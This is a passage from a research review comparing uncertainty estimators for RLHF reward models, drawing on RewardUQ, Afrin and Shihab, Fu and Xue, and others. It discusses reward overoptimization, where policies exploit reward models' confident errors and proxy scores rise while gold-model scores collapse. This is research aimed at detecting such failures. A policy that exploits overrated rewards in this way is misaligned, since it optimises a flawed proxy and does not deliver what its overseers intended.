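*RewardUQ* (February 2026) is the most systematic recent comparison and covers more estimators, but it goes back to testing on held-out data. It compares an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout in a policy trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear head. These were trained on preference comparisons from UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The underlying language models were either general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions with up to 8 billion that other researchers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. LoRA and dropout were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because they take more computation. The test comparisons came from RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat,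 safety and reasoning.

Each method gives a response an interval, the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counts as *confident* if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Rewards of 2 ± 0.5 and 0.5 ± 0.5 make a confident prediction, while 2 ± 1 and 0.5 ± 1 do not. The *confident-true rate* is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the *confident-false rate* is the share on which it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score,

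$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w},$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons that the model gets right. The table applies these measures to three invented reward models, each of which is right on 80 of 100 comparisons.

| Reward model | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and wrong | Right when confident | Ranking score |
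|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 95% | 0.42 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 82% | 0.42 |
| C, with no uncertainty estimate | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.40 |

Model A's confidence is informative, but model B is right 82% of the time when confident and 80% overall, so its confidence adds little information. If optimization pushes the policy toward overrated responses, B's 15 confident mistakes are much more dangerous than A's two. Yet A and B get the same ranking score, and C, which gives no uncertainty estimate, scores just below them. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs that may not suit every use. The two rates are more useful when read separately.

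The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and for them the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of estimator. On general Qwen 3 models, both did worse than LoRA and dropout.

Starting from a model already fine-tuned to judge responses helps the estimators partly by making them more accurate. The ranking score of a model like C, which has no uncertainty estimate, would rise from 0.24 to 0.62 if its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. *RewardUQ* reports that the fine-tuned models also had a better balance between confident right and confident wrong answers. The comparison between estimators also depends on the width of the intervals, since dropout and the ensemble of heads used two standard deviations and the linear head used only half of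 one.

Calibration was good for the two models examined in the main text, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For every method, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the interval bounds was below 0.01. The project page for *RewardUQ* makes the same claim for all configurations, with a looser limit of 0.04 for the bounds. The paper's appendix, however, says only that errors typically stay below these limits, and it reports a sharp rise in the bound error for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

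A method can also keep its bound error low by giving wide intervals. The error counts only the cases where the observed rate falls outside the bounds, so a method that gave every comparison an interval from 0% to 100% would have zero error.

These results don't conflict with the shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because the test responses in *RewardUQ* had never been selected for high scores from the reward models under test. *RewardUQ* left out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other factors that affect such training. This makes the benchmark a useful first filter. An estimator that makes many confident mistakes on ordinary comparisons is a poor candidate for a penalty, but one that passes could still behave like the reward model with the invented citations.

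Banerjee and colleagues found that identically trained reward heads disagreed about the difference between two responses' rewards on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons. Constant offsets between heads cancel in that difference, so the heads had learned different preferences. But the finding doesn't show that they disagreed most where they were wrong, so it leaves open whether their disagreement can be trusted once the policy has changed.

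### Tests on selected and optimised responses

Afrin and Shihab come closer to a convincing test. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of several hundred school mathematics problems, and panels of up to five reward models scored them to pick the best. The known answers gave an independent check on those picks. They used 120 held-out problems to compare ways of combining the scores.

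| Rule for combining five scores | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| Average | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 44 of the problems, but every rule selected a correct solution for fewer than half of those. Penalizing uncertainty led to a correct choice on one more problem than plain averaging, which is no evidence of a benefit. Compared with using single models, averaging all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced the overrating of the chosen solutions. A stronger test would need a policy trained against the reward models and a better solver, since only 3% of this one's solutions were correct. Afrin and Shihab did train a policy this way, but with only three training runs per method the result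 was inconclusive.

They also tried to use the known answers to guarantee a limit on overrating. With 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated error variance was about 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs.

Fu and Xue (2026) trained policies but tracked rewards, not uncertainty. Their paper, *UMM-RM*, proposes a reward model that merges several specialised sub-networks into one. In their reinforcement learning runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, an ordinary reward model's score trended upwards while the score from a larger "gold" model rose early and then collapsed. The gold model had trained on the same comparisons, so it could have missed mistakes that both models shared.

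The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues includes optimised policies, mathematics answers that can be checked, and a measure of disagreement among three reward models. The reward models are copies of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different random samples of the same data, which is the kind of ensemble most likely to share errors. They report disagreement as an average for each version of the policy. Testing whether uncertainty is highest where the reward is too high would require comparing the disagreement on each response with whether its answer was correct.

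Such a test is easy in mathematics because anyone can check the answer, but open-ended writing is harder to judge. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, neither of which belonged to the ensembles. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that scored high with one judge tended, if anything, to score lower with the other. Whether an uncertainty estimate passes the test on open-ended writing could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

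For open-ended text, careful human judgement of the optimised responses is therefore hard to avoid, but it need not take a prohibitive amount of time. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 comparisons would take about 83 hours, while the 100,000 comparisons for a large training set would take about four years of full-time work.
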